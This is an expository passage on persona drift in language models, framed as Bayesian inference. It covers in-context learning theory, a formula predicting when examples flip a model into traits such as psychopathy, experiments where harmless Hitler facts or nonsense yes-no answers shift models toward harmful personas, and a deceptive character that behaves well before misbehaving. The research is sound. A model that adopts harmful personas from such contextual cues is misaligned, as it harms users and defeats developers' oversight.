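*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical account of how training on next tokens could produce an ability like inferring a character from context. The paper is about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

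In their setting, every training document has a hidden concept θ, which governs what tends to follow what. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, might go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model never sees θ, but to predict the rest of a document well it has to work out which θ produced the beginning. If it predicts perfectly, its output obeys

*p*(output | prompt) = Σ *p*(output | θ, prompt) · *p*(θ | prompt),

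where the sum runs over all concepts. The model in effect predicts under every concept at once, and weights each prediction by how probable the prompt makes that concept. As the prompt gives more evidence for one concept, the others stop mattering. "Persona" can stand in for "concept" here, although Xie and colleagues were writing about tasks.

Their example prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". But the prompt as a whole is off-distribution, and so are the transitions between its lines, because a biography does not usually go from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's.

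Xie and colleagues proved that a model need not fail on such a prompt. Let θ* be the concept that the examples share, and let *n* be the number of examples. The weight of a rival concept θ, relative to θ*, is its prior probability compared with that of θ*, multiplied by exp(*n* · *r*), where

*r* = (1/*n*) · log [*p*(prompt | θ) / *p*(prompt | θ*)].

If *r* settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

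The inference depends on the ratio of the prompt's probabilities under the two concepts, θ* and θ, even if both are tiny. Suppose that each unnatural jump has a probability of one in a million under either concept. Twenty jumps then multiply both probabilities by 10⁻¹²⁰, which cancels in the ratio. If each example is also twice as probable under θ* as under θ, twenty examples make the prompt about a million times as probable under θ* as under θ.

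In practice, a jump may be somewhat less odd under the wrong concept than under the right one, so the factors don't cancel exactly. The theorem therefore needs a condition, which Xie and colleagues call distinguishability:

Σ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side sums how strongly each token in an example distinguishes θ* from θ on average. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two concepts' probabilities. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the start of an example and the separator before it. If an example provides 0.7 units of evidence and at most 0.2 units are misleading, at least 0.5 units remain. At 0.5 units each, twenty examples reduce θ's weight by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Longer examples help because they contain more tokens that provide evidence.

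The proof assumes that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly, and that θ* is among the concepts in it. A defender of the breakdown reading will deny the first assumption, since real models are most likely to be inaccurate where training data is scarce. But the defender must then show that the model's predictions in a long chat are worse than those of a perfect predictor of the training text, not just that a long chat is an improbable string.

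Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the hidden-concept structure of the training data. Their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Unlike an ideal reasoner that treats the examples as independent, the networks were affected by the order of the examples, and in some settings they did better with no examples.

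The experiments in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) come closer to testing whether a model can infer a character. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. They then gave the models a conversation history containing German replies, without naming the chatbot, and asked about its name and behaviour. After reading replies typical of Pangolin, the fine-tuned model became more likely to identify itself as Pangolin. The description and the behaviour had never appeared together in this fine-tuning, so the model had to connect them when it read the conversation.

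### A formula for changing persona

If context works as evidence, it should be possible to predict how much of it a change of persona takes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derived a formula for this. They consider two hypotheses, a target persona *c*, such as a psychopath, and everything else, *c′*. By Bayes' rule, after the model has read a context *x*,

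log [*p*(*c* | *x*) / *p*(*c′* | *x*)] = log [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c′*)] + log [*p*(*x* | *c*) / *p*(*x* | *c′*)].

The left side is the log odds of the persona. The first term on the right is the log odds before any evidence, and the second is the evidence from the context.

Suppose the context consists of *N* questions, each with the answer that the target persona would give. If every answer were an equally strong and independent piece of evidence, the second term would grow in proportion to *N*. Experiments with long lists of examples had found slower growth. A model's surprise at the *n*th answer, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer, falls roughly as *A*/*n*^α above some minimum. Summing this from the first example to the *N*th gives approximately *AN*^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues write γ for *A*/(1−α) and arrive at

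log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α).

The terms have the following meanings.

- *b* is the log odds of the persona before any examples. It is negative if the persona starts out unlikely.
- γ is the strength of the evidence. A persona whose answers differ sharply from the Assistant's should have a larger γ.
- α is the rate at which further examples lose force. At α = 0 the hundredth example counts for as much as the first.
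- *m* is the strength of activation steering, a technique in which researchers add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards a trait, and *a* is the model's sensitivity to that push.

Steering belongs with *b* because it adds the same amount whatever the context contains, as a change in the prior would. The discount α does not follow from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues included it to match the slower growth that others had measured. Some discounting would make sense if examples overlap, since a reader learns less from ten statements expressing the same contempt for other people than from ten unrelated facts.

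The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Solving for *N* gives the crossover point

*N** = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

For example, without steering and with *b* = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the log odds of the persona are −6 + 1.5√*N*, and its probability is 1/(1 + *e*^(−log odds)).

| Examples *N* | Evidence 1.5√*N* | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
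| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 36 | 9 | 3 | 0.95 |

The first example adds 1.5 to the log odds, and the thirty-sixth adds only about 0.13. Yet the model's behaviour barely changes over the first four examples, then changes rapidly between the ninth and the twenty-fifth. A sudden change late in a conversation therefore doesn't require a sudden cause, or a length at which the model stops working.

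Lowering *b* from −6 to −12 makes the persona about 400 times less likely at the start but only quadruples the crossover point, from 16 examples to 64. Steering also moves the crossover point. Adding 2 to the log odds lowers it from 16 examples to about 7, and subtracting 2 raises it to about 28.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each yes-or-no question asked whether the model would make a given statement. The targets were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of moral nihilism. The contexts contained between 0 and 128 answered questions, and they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly chosen sequences at each length.

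They repeated this at 29 steering strengths and fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α separately for each persona. The predictions correlated with the model's behaviour on held-out data at *r* = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was the same for Qwen2.5 7B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula also predicted the crossover points, with correlations of 0.97 for the small Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The large Llama took on the personas after only a few examples.

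The researchers held out data from a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, and the remaining data still covered every context length. So the result doesn't show that fitting the formula to the first 20 turns of a conversation would predict the hundredth, which a forecast of drift would require. A high correlation is also easier to achieve when most values lie near 0 or 1, because any curve that rises in about the right place will fit fairly well.

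Averaging can also hide abrupt changes. If each sequence changed the model's behavior abruptly, but at a different point, the average over 100 sequences would still be a smooth S-shaped curve. The fit is therefore better evidence that the formula describes many contexts together than that it describes what happens within one of them. Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than raw data.

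The choice of task also made a good fit more likely. The personas were selected so that the models would take them up fully within 128 examples, and every example in a context pointed to the same persona. In real conversations the evidence is mixed. A user may be hostile for three messages and then ask for a recipe, while the Assistant's own polite replies continue to be evidence that it is still the Assistant. Another task switched around the labels for good, neutral and bad financial news, and the correlation there was 0.96. Although this task had three possible answers, it still compared only two hypotheses, the normal labelling and the switched one. For personas to which the model already gave a high probability, the correlation fell to 0.87.

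Steering matched the formula only within limits. Very strong steering brought answers back towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples in the context. This is a clear case of a model failing when researchers push its internal state outside the usual range.

*N* is also a poor measure of evidence when the examples repeat each other. Hu, Luo and colleagues conclude in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that repeating an identical assertion in a prompt without limit does not make a model adopt every asserted answer, contrary to a common intuition. This resistance to repetition is compatible with the inference reading, since a careful reader wouldn't count the hundredth copy of a sentence as fresh evidence either. But it means that nobody can predict a persona from the number of turns alone.

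### A whole character from harmless facts

In 2026, researchers tried richer evidence than yes-or-no answers to a personality test. They gave models short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. No single fact identified him, and none was about politics or ethics. The researchers then asked the model either who it was or an unrelated question, starting a fresh conversation each time, and a second model judged the replies.

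The share of replies in which Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler rose along the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues describe. The crossover came at about six facts, and by fifteen nearly all the replies identified the model as Hitler. GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90%. As the models identified as Hitler more often, their answers to unrelated questions became less aligned. On a 0-to-100 alignment scale, GPT-4.1 dropped to between 70 and 80 with 32 facts, and Llama dropped much further. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because many of those questions had little to do with topics on which Hitler would answer differently.

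None of the facts was itself hostile or immoral, so the models could not simply have been copying the tone of the context. The harmful answers had to come from what the models had learned elsewhere about the person the facts describe.

The researchers also built a context that mixed facts about Hitler, placed between a pair of tags, with an equal amount of untagged answers from an ordinary AI ("As an AI, I don't have a birthplace"). Llama answered as Hitler almost every time when the final question had tags, and stayed closer to the Assistant when it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. The same history could thus support either character, and a general loss of control over the Assistant persona would not make the choice depend on whether the last message had tags.

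The same researchers also tried lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and old-fashioned bird names, using up to 90 examples, and saw essentially no change of persona. Yet training a model on the bird names can make it answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The researchers suggest that examples in a context can bring out a character only if the model already has a coherent one that matches them. This is plausible but hard to check, because so far the main evidence that a model has such a character is that examples in a context can bring it out.

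A model's resistance also depended on the character. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, but when the prompt set the year to 1984, a single example made about 44% of its replies match the killer from the first *Terminator* film. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples. In the formula, *b* and γ are specific to each pair of model and persona, so no single number describes how firmly a model holds to being the Assistant.

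The group tested the prior directly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filling its context with evidence that it was an AI. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment score. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the evidence recovered 14%. The formula predicts a smaller recovery after more training, because more training makes the starting odds more extreme.

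In models with less of this training, the first four to eight pieces of counter-evidence made the Hitler persona more likely. The researchers think the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and at first influenced the models more than the content did. If so, a model can use the format of a message as evidence about who is speaking.

How far these results apply to ordinary drift depends on what the models were doing. When a reader tried to repeat the experiment with fifteen facts, Llama replied that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. The researchers had seen the same thing, and conceded that their method produces largely role play, in which the model works out that the user wants a certain persona and supplies it. The model is still inferring from context, but it is inferring a request. A person who spends two hours arguing with a chatbot hasn't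 asked it to become hostile, and the experiment can't show that the model would infer a hostile character from the argument.

### Evidence of one bit at a time

An implied request is much less plausible in an experiment from *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Feng and Radmard, 2025), where a model answered nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" with only yes or no. The questions have no connection to safety, and a human reader could learn nothing about a character from the answers.

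The procedure had two stages (Radmard, 2025). The researchers first told a model to be either well behaved or harmful in one area, such as medical or financial advice, and had it answer questions in that area. They then asked it the nonsense questions and measured how much more likely it was to answer yes under one persona than under the other. In the second stage, they removed the instructions and the bad advice and started a new context that contained only the nonsense questions that best distinguished the personas, with the answers typical of one persona.

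In Mistral Small 24B, answers taken from the harmful persona made harmful advice more likely in the new context, and the effect spread from the original area of advice to others. The comparison context had the same questions in the same order but with random answers, so the difference came from the pattern of yes and no answers rather than from length or subject matter.

Such weak clues could matter when there are many of them. Suppose the harmful persona says yes to a question 60% of the time and the Assistant 50% of the time. One yes adds log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, to the log odds. If the answers were independent and there were no discount, 33 yes answers would overcome prior log odds of −6. A long conversation contains thousands of small choices of wording that might carry such evidence without any user noticing.

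The experiment doesn't show that ordinary conversations have this effect, because the researchers amplified it by selecting the most informative questions, which ordinary users don't do. They also compared the probabilities that the model gave to good and bad answers written beforehand, rather than judging new replies, so a measurable shift might not have changed what a user would read.

The results were also uneven. Llama 3.1 8B's financial advice hardly responded to any of the contexts, and only the contexts taken from medical advice affected every area. When the researchers removed the original persona instruction but left the bad advice in place before collecting Mistral's yes-or-no answers, the effect reversed, and those answers made later advice safer. Radmard suggests the model had adopted a defensive persona in response to unexplained dangerous advice in its context. That may be right,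 but a theory is difficult to refute if it allows a new persona to explain each surprising result. The reversal would be better evidence for the inference reading if someone had predicted it.

### What changes inside the model

Bigelow and colleagues call the quantity in their formula a belief, but they estimate it from the probabilities of yes and no answers. A model might give a persona's answers without representing them as true, as an actor can say that the earth is flat. An experimenter can test for this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations, and checking its output while the model speaks in character.

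*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe could predict from a model's activations, before the model began to answer, whether its answer would be truthful. The probe did no better than chance at the instruction, which was the same for every question, but it improved as the model read more of the question and was best at the end. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model gradually infers a truthful or an untruthful persona from the question's style or false assumptions. Some of the signal could instead reflect the question's difficulty, since a model is more likely to answer hard questions wrongly whatever persona it has adopted.

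Marks and colleagues cite work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. System prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning can all shift the activations along the same directions, and shifting them artificially produces the matching behaviour. This supports the view that context and training act on a shared internal state, which is the assumption behind adding them together in the formula.

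Feng and Radmard's experiment gave more mixed results. In the later layers, the yes-or-no answers mostly shifted the activations in the same direction as they shifted the advice. In earlier layers, answers from the well-behaved persona often pushed the model towards alignment whichever way the advice went, and the direction of the effect switched once or twice before settling at about the fourteenth layer. Radmard does not explain the early-layer results.

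These measurements don't establish whether a model that has taken on a character also represents that character's claims as true. Early results from the group that ran the Hitler experiment suggest that models adopt personas more fully after fine-tuning, while examples in a context usually produce role play. Replies also varied within the same experiment. In some, the model showed that it knew it was imitating someone and answered in the first or third person, and in others it showed no such awareness.

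## When conditioning on context counts as correct

Whether drift counts as correct inference depends on the standard, because drift can be accurate prediction and still be unacceptable behaviour. People who discuss it use at least three standards. Fidelity is how closely a model's predictions match its training distribution. Coherence is whether its probabilities obey the rules of probability as the context grows. Fitness is whether its output does what developers and users want.

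### Where the standards come apart

If *P* is again the distribution of the training text, a perfectly faithful model that has read a context *c* gives the next token *x* the probability

*P*(*x* | *c*) = *P*(*c*, *x*) / *P*(*c*).

If *P*(*c*) is zero, the right side is zero divided by zero, and no continuation is more faithful than another. Nearly every new long context has zero probability if *P* describes the actual collection of training documents, but almost any readable text has a tiny positive probability if *P* describes the process by which people write. In the second case, a faithful continuation exists, though nobody can measure it. Xie and colleagues' argument about odd prompts needs this second meaning, because the tiny probabilities have to cancel in a ratio, which is impossible if they are zero.

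The special tokens that mark turns in a chat are a clearer case. Developers invent them, so ordinary web text doesn't contain them, and pretraining alone doesn't define a faithful continuation of a chat transcript. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect Mega Post*, a 2023 essay by Cleo Nardo about the characters in language models, pointed out that such a token has no meaning until developers train the model on examples of its use. Example conversations in post-training supply a distribution to match, but rewards don't, because they only make some replies score higher than others.

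The definition of coherence doesn't involve the training text. A model could start from an absurd prior, update it perfectly by Bayes' rule, and be coherent while getting nearly everything wrong.

Fidelity doesn't guarantee useful answers either, even in a short context. Nardo's example is the riddle "what's brown and sticky?" A perfect model of internet text would answer "a stick", because that is how the joke goes, even though sticks aren't sticky. Nardo argued that a better model of the internet is more likely to repeat common misconceptions.

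### A careful character and a careless one

A small example separates what coherence allows from what it rules out. Suppose one of two characters is writing out a series of steps. The careful one errs on 1% of steps and the careless one on 20%. The model starts with a probability of 95% for the careful character and 5% for the careless one, so the chance of an error on the first step is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195.

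If the first step is an error, Bayes' rule gives the careless character a probability of 0.05 × 0.20 / 0.0195, or about 51%.

| First step | Chance of this | Probability of "careless" afterwards | Chance of an error on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.95% | 51.3% | 10.7% |
| Correct | 98.05% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Weighted average | | 5.0% | 1.95% |

An error multiplies the odds of "careless" by 20, while a correct step multiplies them by 0.81, so it takes about 14 correct steps to undo one error. A second error straight after the first raises the probability of "careless" to 95%. When the model writes the steps itself, it samples each one from its own predictions and then treats it as evidence. A run with an early error or two can therefore settle into the careless character without any fault in the model's reasoning.

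But the average stays the same at every step, because the rare large rise exactly balances the common small fall. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale when its expected future value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. Eventually, about 5% of runs settle on the careless character and 95% on the careful one, as if the model had drawn a character at the start and kept it.

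Coherent prediction of fixed characters could therefore explain why a few conversations go badly wrong while most don't, but not a rise in the average error rate. The falling accuracy that Sinha and colleagues measured across many runs must have some further cause.

Nardo's essay originally claimed that a model can lock in to a deceptive character but not to a good one. A deceptive character can behave well for a while before misbehaving, but a sincerely good one never misbehaves, so a single bad line permanently rules out the good character. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation must end in collapse. Commenters replied with a counterexample much like the case above. Suppose the good character always writes A, the deceiver writes A or B with equal probability, and each character starts with a probability of 50%. Every A then doubles the odds in favour of the good character, and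 as the conversation grows, the chance of having seen a B approaches 50% but never exceeds it. Nardo conceded that the argument had been sloppy.

Other commenters tried to defend the conclusion by pointing out that a model can read only a limited stretch of text. If it sees only the last ten outputs, the deceiver's probability can't fall below 1 in 1,025, even after a long run of As. Each new output then has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, so a B will eventually appear. If the deceiver outputs only B from then on, the change is permanent. This floor hardly matters with a window of hundreds of thousands of tokens, but compaction could cause a similar problem. A summary that records one serious mistake and omits fifty routine successes gives the model much stronger evidence of carelessness than the full transcript did.

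The steady 5% also depends on the characters staying the same, and characters in stories often change. Suppose the careful character has a 0.1% chance at each step of becoming careless for good. After 100 steps, the probability that a careless character is writing rises from 5% to 14%, and the average error rate from 1.95% to 3.7%. The model is still coherent, because its forecast for step 100 was 3.7% from the start. A coherent predictor can therefore drift in one direction on average if its training text does. It is less clear whether characters in that text are corrupted more often than they are redeemed. Marks and colleagues had *Breaking Bad* in mind, but one of Nardo's commenters noted that villains in stories are sometimes redeemed.

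The average can also move for two ordinary reasons. One is that the text may not arrive with the probabilities the model gave it. For example, a user who is ruder than the model expects supplies evidence in one direction. The other is how the software picks tokens. If it always took the most probable step, the model in the example would never err, and its probability for the careless character would fall steadily.

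### A model's own words as evidence

In the example, a model's own slip counts as evidence in the same way as anyone else's. That is right for someone reading a finished document, because the writer knew things the reader doesn't and the words reveal some of them. But a sentence the model has just sampled contains no new information about the world, because the model drew it from its own uncertain predictions.

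*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew. When the model watches the expert open a box, it correctly infers that the prize is in that box. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and makes the same inference from its own choice. It becomes certain that the box holds the prize, although the true chance is one half.

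Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, a term from the theory of causation for a value that someone sets from outside. An intervention reveals nothing about the facts that would normally have produced that value. Let *θ* be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what happens next. The two ways of updating, each up to a constant factor, are

conditioning: *P*(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) · *P*(*a* | *θ*) · *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*)

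intervening: *P*(*θ* | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(*θ*) · *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*).

The only difference is the factor *P*(*a* | *θ*), which represents the evidence about *θ* that an expert's choice of *a* would have provided. An agent that intervenes learns from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

Conditioning on its own actions can even make a model more confident in a choice that has just failed. In another of their examples, a model imitates an expert at a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide by three the odds that arm 3, rather than any one other arm, is the best. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, so treating the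 pull as an expert's multiplies those odds by six. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds in favour of arm 3.

Ortega and colleagues report three runs of 20 pulls for each method. One conditioning run pulled the same poor arm 19 times and won only 5 times, another settled on a different poor arm, and the third found the best one. All three intervening runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs are too few to estimate how often lock-in happens, but the arithmetic shows why it happens. The martingale does not protect the conditioning model here, because the payouts come from the machine and not from the model's own predictions.

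If the model with the careful and careless characters treated its own steps as interventions, it would never update on its errors. The probability of the careless character would therefore stay at 5%, and every step would have a 1.95% chance of error. Over 100 steps, the expected number of errors would be 1.95 whether the model conditioned or intervened, but the errors would be distributed differently across runs. With conditioning, 5% of runs contain about 20 errors each, and 35% contain none. With intervening, almost no run has that many errors, but only 14% have none.

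Ortega and colleagues argue that in a chatbot, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, and that a model that doesn't distinguish between them will delude itself. This amounts to a third position on drift, that a model is right to condition on its own words if it only predicts text, but not if it has to act on what it writes. For a model that acts, the behaviour is a mistake even when the context is familiar and the prediction accurate, as the inference reading holds.

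This does little harm if there is no hidden fact or the observations already reveal it, because, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge, the two formulas then give nearly the same answer. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, every number the model needs is in its context, so one wrong total shouldn't mislead it about the next number to add. A wrong total could still affect what the model infers about how careful the person adding the numbers is.

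*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this kind of hidden fact, the identity of the agent, with a card game. A player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, opening with hearts wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners opened with hearts, because most of those who opened with diamonds chose hearts later and lost. A model trained on these games and asked to play like a winner therefore opens with hearts two-thirds of the time. It would play the remaining rounds perfectly after opening with diamonds, but it chooses its first move as if a weaker player were going to make the others.

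They also describe a more familiar case, in which a language model that can't identify a research paper's author guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of its context, and the model then continues as if Maxwell's authorship were established.

Retraining the model on the games it wins solves the card player's problem. The odds that it opens with diamonds start at 1 to 2 and double with every round of retraining, reaching 1 to 1, then 2 to 1, then 4 to 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit, in a formal setting with a clear reward, and small models playing simple games improved as they predicted. Ortega and colleagues had warned that retraining a model on its own text only confirms its delusions. The two claims are compatible because the retraining that helps includes the real outcomes of the model's actions.

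Current agents already get this kind of practice in post-training with rewards, and chat markers let them tell their own words from the user's. They have therefore had the chance to learn that their own words are weak evidence about the world, so the third position describes a purely pretrained model better than it describes an agent in late 2026. Neither paper measures how far language models have learned this.

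### Testing whether models update coherently

A coherent predictor shouldn't change its average forecast merely by imagining more data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, describe a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose researchers ask a language model to fill in the other 50 one at a time. Its forecast for a given patient should be the same, on average, whether it makes that forecast first or after inventing results for 20 others. In symbols, for every *k*,

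*p*(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) = *p*(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ).

The right side averages over everything the model might generate in between. Researchers test the martingale property in this form. The property is required only for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as the patients in a trial or repeated tosses of one coin. Falck and colleagues call a violation an "introspective hallucination", because the model's average prediction changes when it conditions on its own output.

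Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin tosses to continue. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a coherent predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more of them fell outside it. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over 50 further draws. They concluded that learning from context in these models is not Bayesian.

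The breakdown reading would predict this growth with length. Falck and colleagues note that small chances of deviating add up over a long path, as small chances of error do in a long task. They thought long paths would make the hypothesis too easy to refute, so they concentrated on short continuations.

Falck and colleagues used artificial tasks and models that are now old. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Atkinson, 2025) compared pretrained models from five families, all without post-training, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated their beliefs more coherently. In Falck and colleagues' coin test, the older GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may be the reason. Pretraining may therefore improve coherence and post-training reduce it, but nobody has run these tests on the same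 recent models before and after post-training.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in one response, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This is the opposite of drift that grows with length, because the model was least coherent when it had little of its own output in context.

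Kim and colleagues reduced the early shift by starting the list with answers the model had given in separate prompts. On a test of common-sense knowledge, asking for a list had cut accuracy from 78% to 50%, and five of these seed answers brought it back to 78%. The seeds made the model more coherent and accurate but less well calibrated, as the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.13 to 0.20.

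Both studies look for a shift in the average over many runs of one prompt. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked across many questions for a shift that depends on where a model starts. They compared the opinion a model expresses at the start of its reasoning, *b*, with the change Δ*b* by the end, and fitted the line

Δ*b* = *β*₁*b* + *β*₀ + error.

For a coherent reasoner the slope *β*₁ should be zero, because the starting opinion should not predict which way the opinion moves on average. A coherent model that starts at 70% can still end near certainty every time, provided it ends at "yes" in 70% of cases and at "no" in the other 30%. A positive slope means that opinions tend to move further the way they already lean. With a slope of 0.1, a starting opinion of 80% would rise on average by six percentage points more than one of 20%.

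He et al. found such entrenchment across many models and prompts, on forecasts, questions of value and decisions about academic papers. Where the right answer was known, more entrenchment went with less accurate forecasts. We would expect this if a model treats its opening guess as evidence for that guess. But a separate model scored the opinions from the written text, and an opening sentence may be more cautious than the model's actual probabilities. The rest of the reasoning would then only bring the text into line with what the model already favoured.

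A model might also depart from coherence by acting as the single most likely character and ignoring the others. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, call this model selection, as opposed to averaging over hypotheses. They gave GPT-3.5 coin tosses that followed a simple pattern, and its output changed sharply from random-looking sequences to exact repetition of the pattern. In the careful and careless example, selection would raise the chance of a second error straight after a first one to 20%, whereas averaging raises it to 10.7%. But a sharp change is only weak evidence for selection, because by the log-odds law of the previous section, averaging also produces an S-shaped curve, which is steep if each toss is strong evidence.

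### When the context repeats one claim

The hundredth copy of a claim adds almost no evidence, because it was nearly certain to follow the first ninety-nine whether or not the claim is true. Hu and colleagues proved that repetition also has a limited effect on transformers of a common design. As the number of identical copies grows, the next-token probabilities approach fixed values that depend on the question, because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose, as a simplification, that one token from the question and *N* copies of a claim all have the same relevance score. The copies then receive *N*/(*N* + 1) of the attention, or 91% for ten copies and 99.9% for a thousand. Once the copies hold nearly all the weight, adding more can't change the average much.

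The proof assumes an infinitely long context window, among other conditions. Hu and colleagues tested six models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters, with up to 1,000 copies. Some answers flipped after very few copies, some only after many, and some never. An estimate of the limit, calculated from the model's internal activations, correctly predicted in 80% to 86% of cases on average whether the answer would change.

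This limit comes from the architecture, though it looks like good judgement, and it applies to any repeated block of text, such as the word "heads" in a record of coin tosses. Each repetition in that record is new evidence. After *N* heads in a row, an observer who began with no idea of the coin's bias should give odds of about *N* to 1 on another head. A transformer's odds would instead approach a ceiling, though perhaps one too high to matter in practice. The limit therefore helps coherence when the text repeats a claim but harms it when the text records real events. Answers that flip only after many copies of a claim are also hard to defend as inference, since the later copies add so little evidence.

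### When every conversation drifts the same way

Two copies of one model talking to each other are a purer case of a model reading its own output. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then tracked each debate as a path. Debates between copies of the same model began in much the same region whichever model was used, then moved towards a different region for each model. This still happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs of selected models returned to similar places.

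When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than in their same-model debates, but seldom halfway between the two models' usual regions. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual region, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in exchanges of symbols with hardly any words.

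If nearly every run moves the same way, the average moves too. That was impossible in the example with two fixed characters, but it isn't necessarily incoherent here, because turns in a conversation are not exchangeable. People tend to state their positions early and thank each other late, so a coherent model's tenth reply need not resemble its first on average. A model that writes by sampling also has, in effect, one consistent forecast of its own future text, which is the average over all the conversations it would produce. If 90% of those conversations end in symbols, the model's probabilities at the first turn already implied a 90% chance of that ending.

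The shared direction counts against a narrower version of the inference reading, in which the model has a fixed set of characters and the conversation only determines which one is speaking. Either the characters would have to develop over time, or something else would have to move the conversation in that direction. Ko and Geiping cite a proposal that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, and these small biases compound. But simple amplification doesn't fit all of their own results. When the models had no side to defend, their opinions settled at levels typical of each model and did not keep growing more extreme.

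Fidelity to training text can't show whether the drift is correct, because ordinary training text contains few if any conversations between two copies of an AI assistant. A stricter test of coherence would use a task in which order carries no information. Researchers could give a model fifty unrelated quiz questions in many random orders and average the accuracy and politeness of its answers at each position. If the fiftieth answer were reliably less accurate or less polite than the first, no mixture of fixed characters could explain the decline.

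## Experiments that separate length from content

At turn 100 of an ordinary conversation, a model has more text in its context than at turn 10, and also more of its own mistakes, so a fall in accuracy between the two is consistent with both explanations of drift. To separate length from content, experimenters write part of the history. For example, if a researcher replaces the model's correct answer at turn 7 with a wrong one, the wrong answer appears in the context at turn 8 as the model's own.

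### Histories with a chosen error rate

Sinha and colleagues separated length from content with their running-total task, in which a model looks up a number each turn and adds it to a total. They wrote histories in the model's own answer format, chose what share of the totals would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because they scored each update separately, a model could still score perfectly after a history full of wrong totals.

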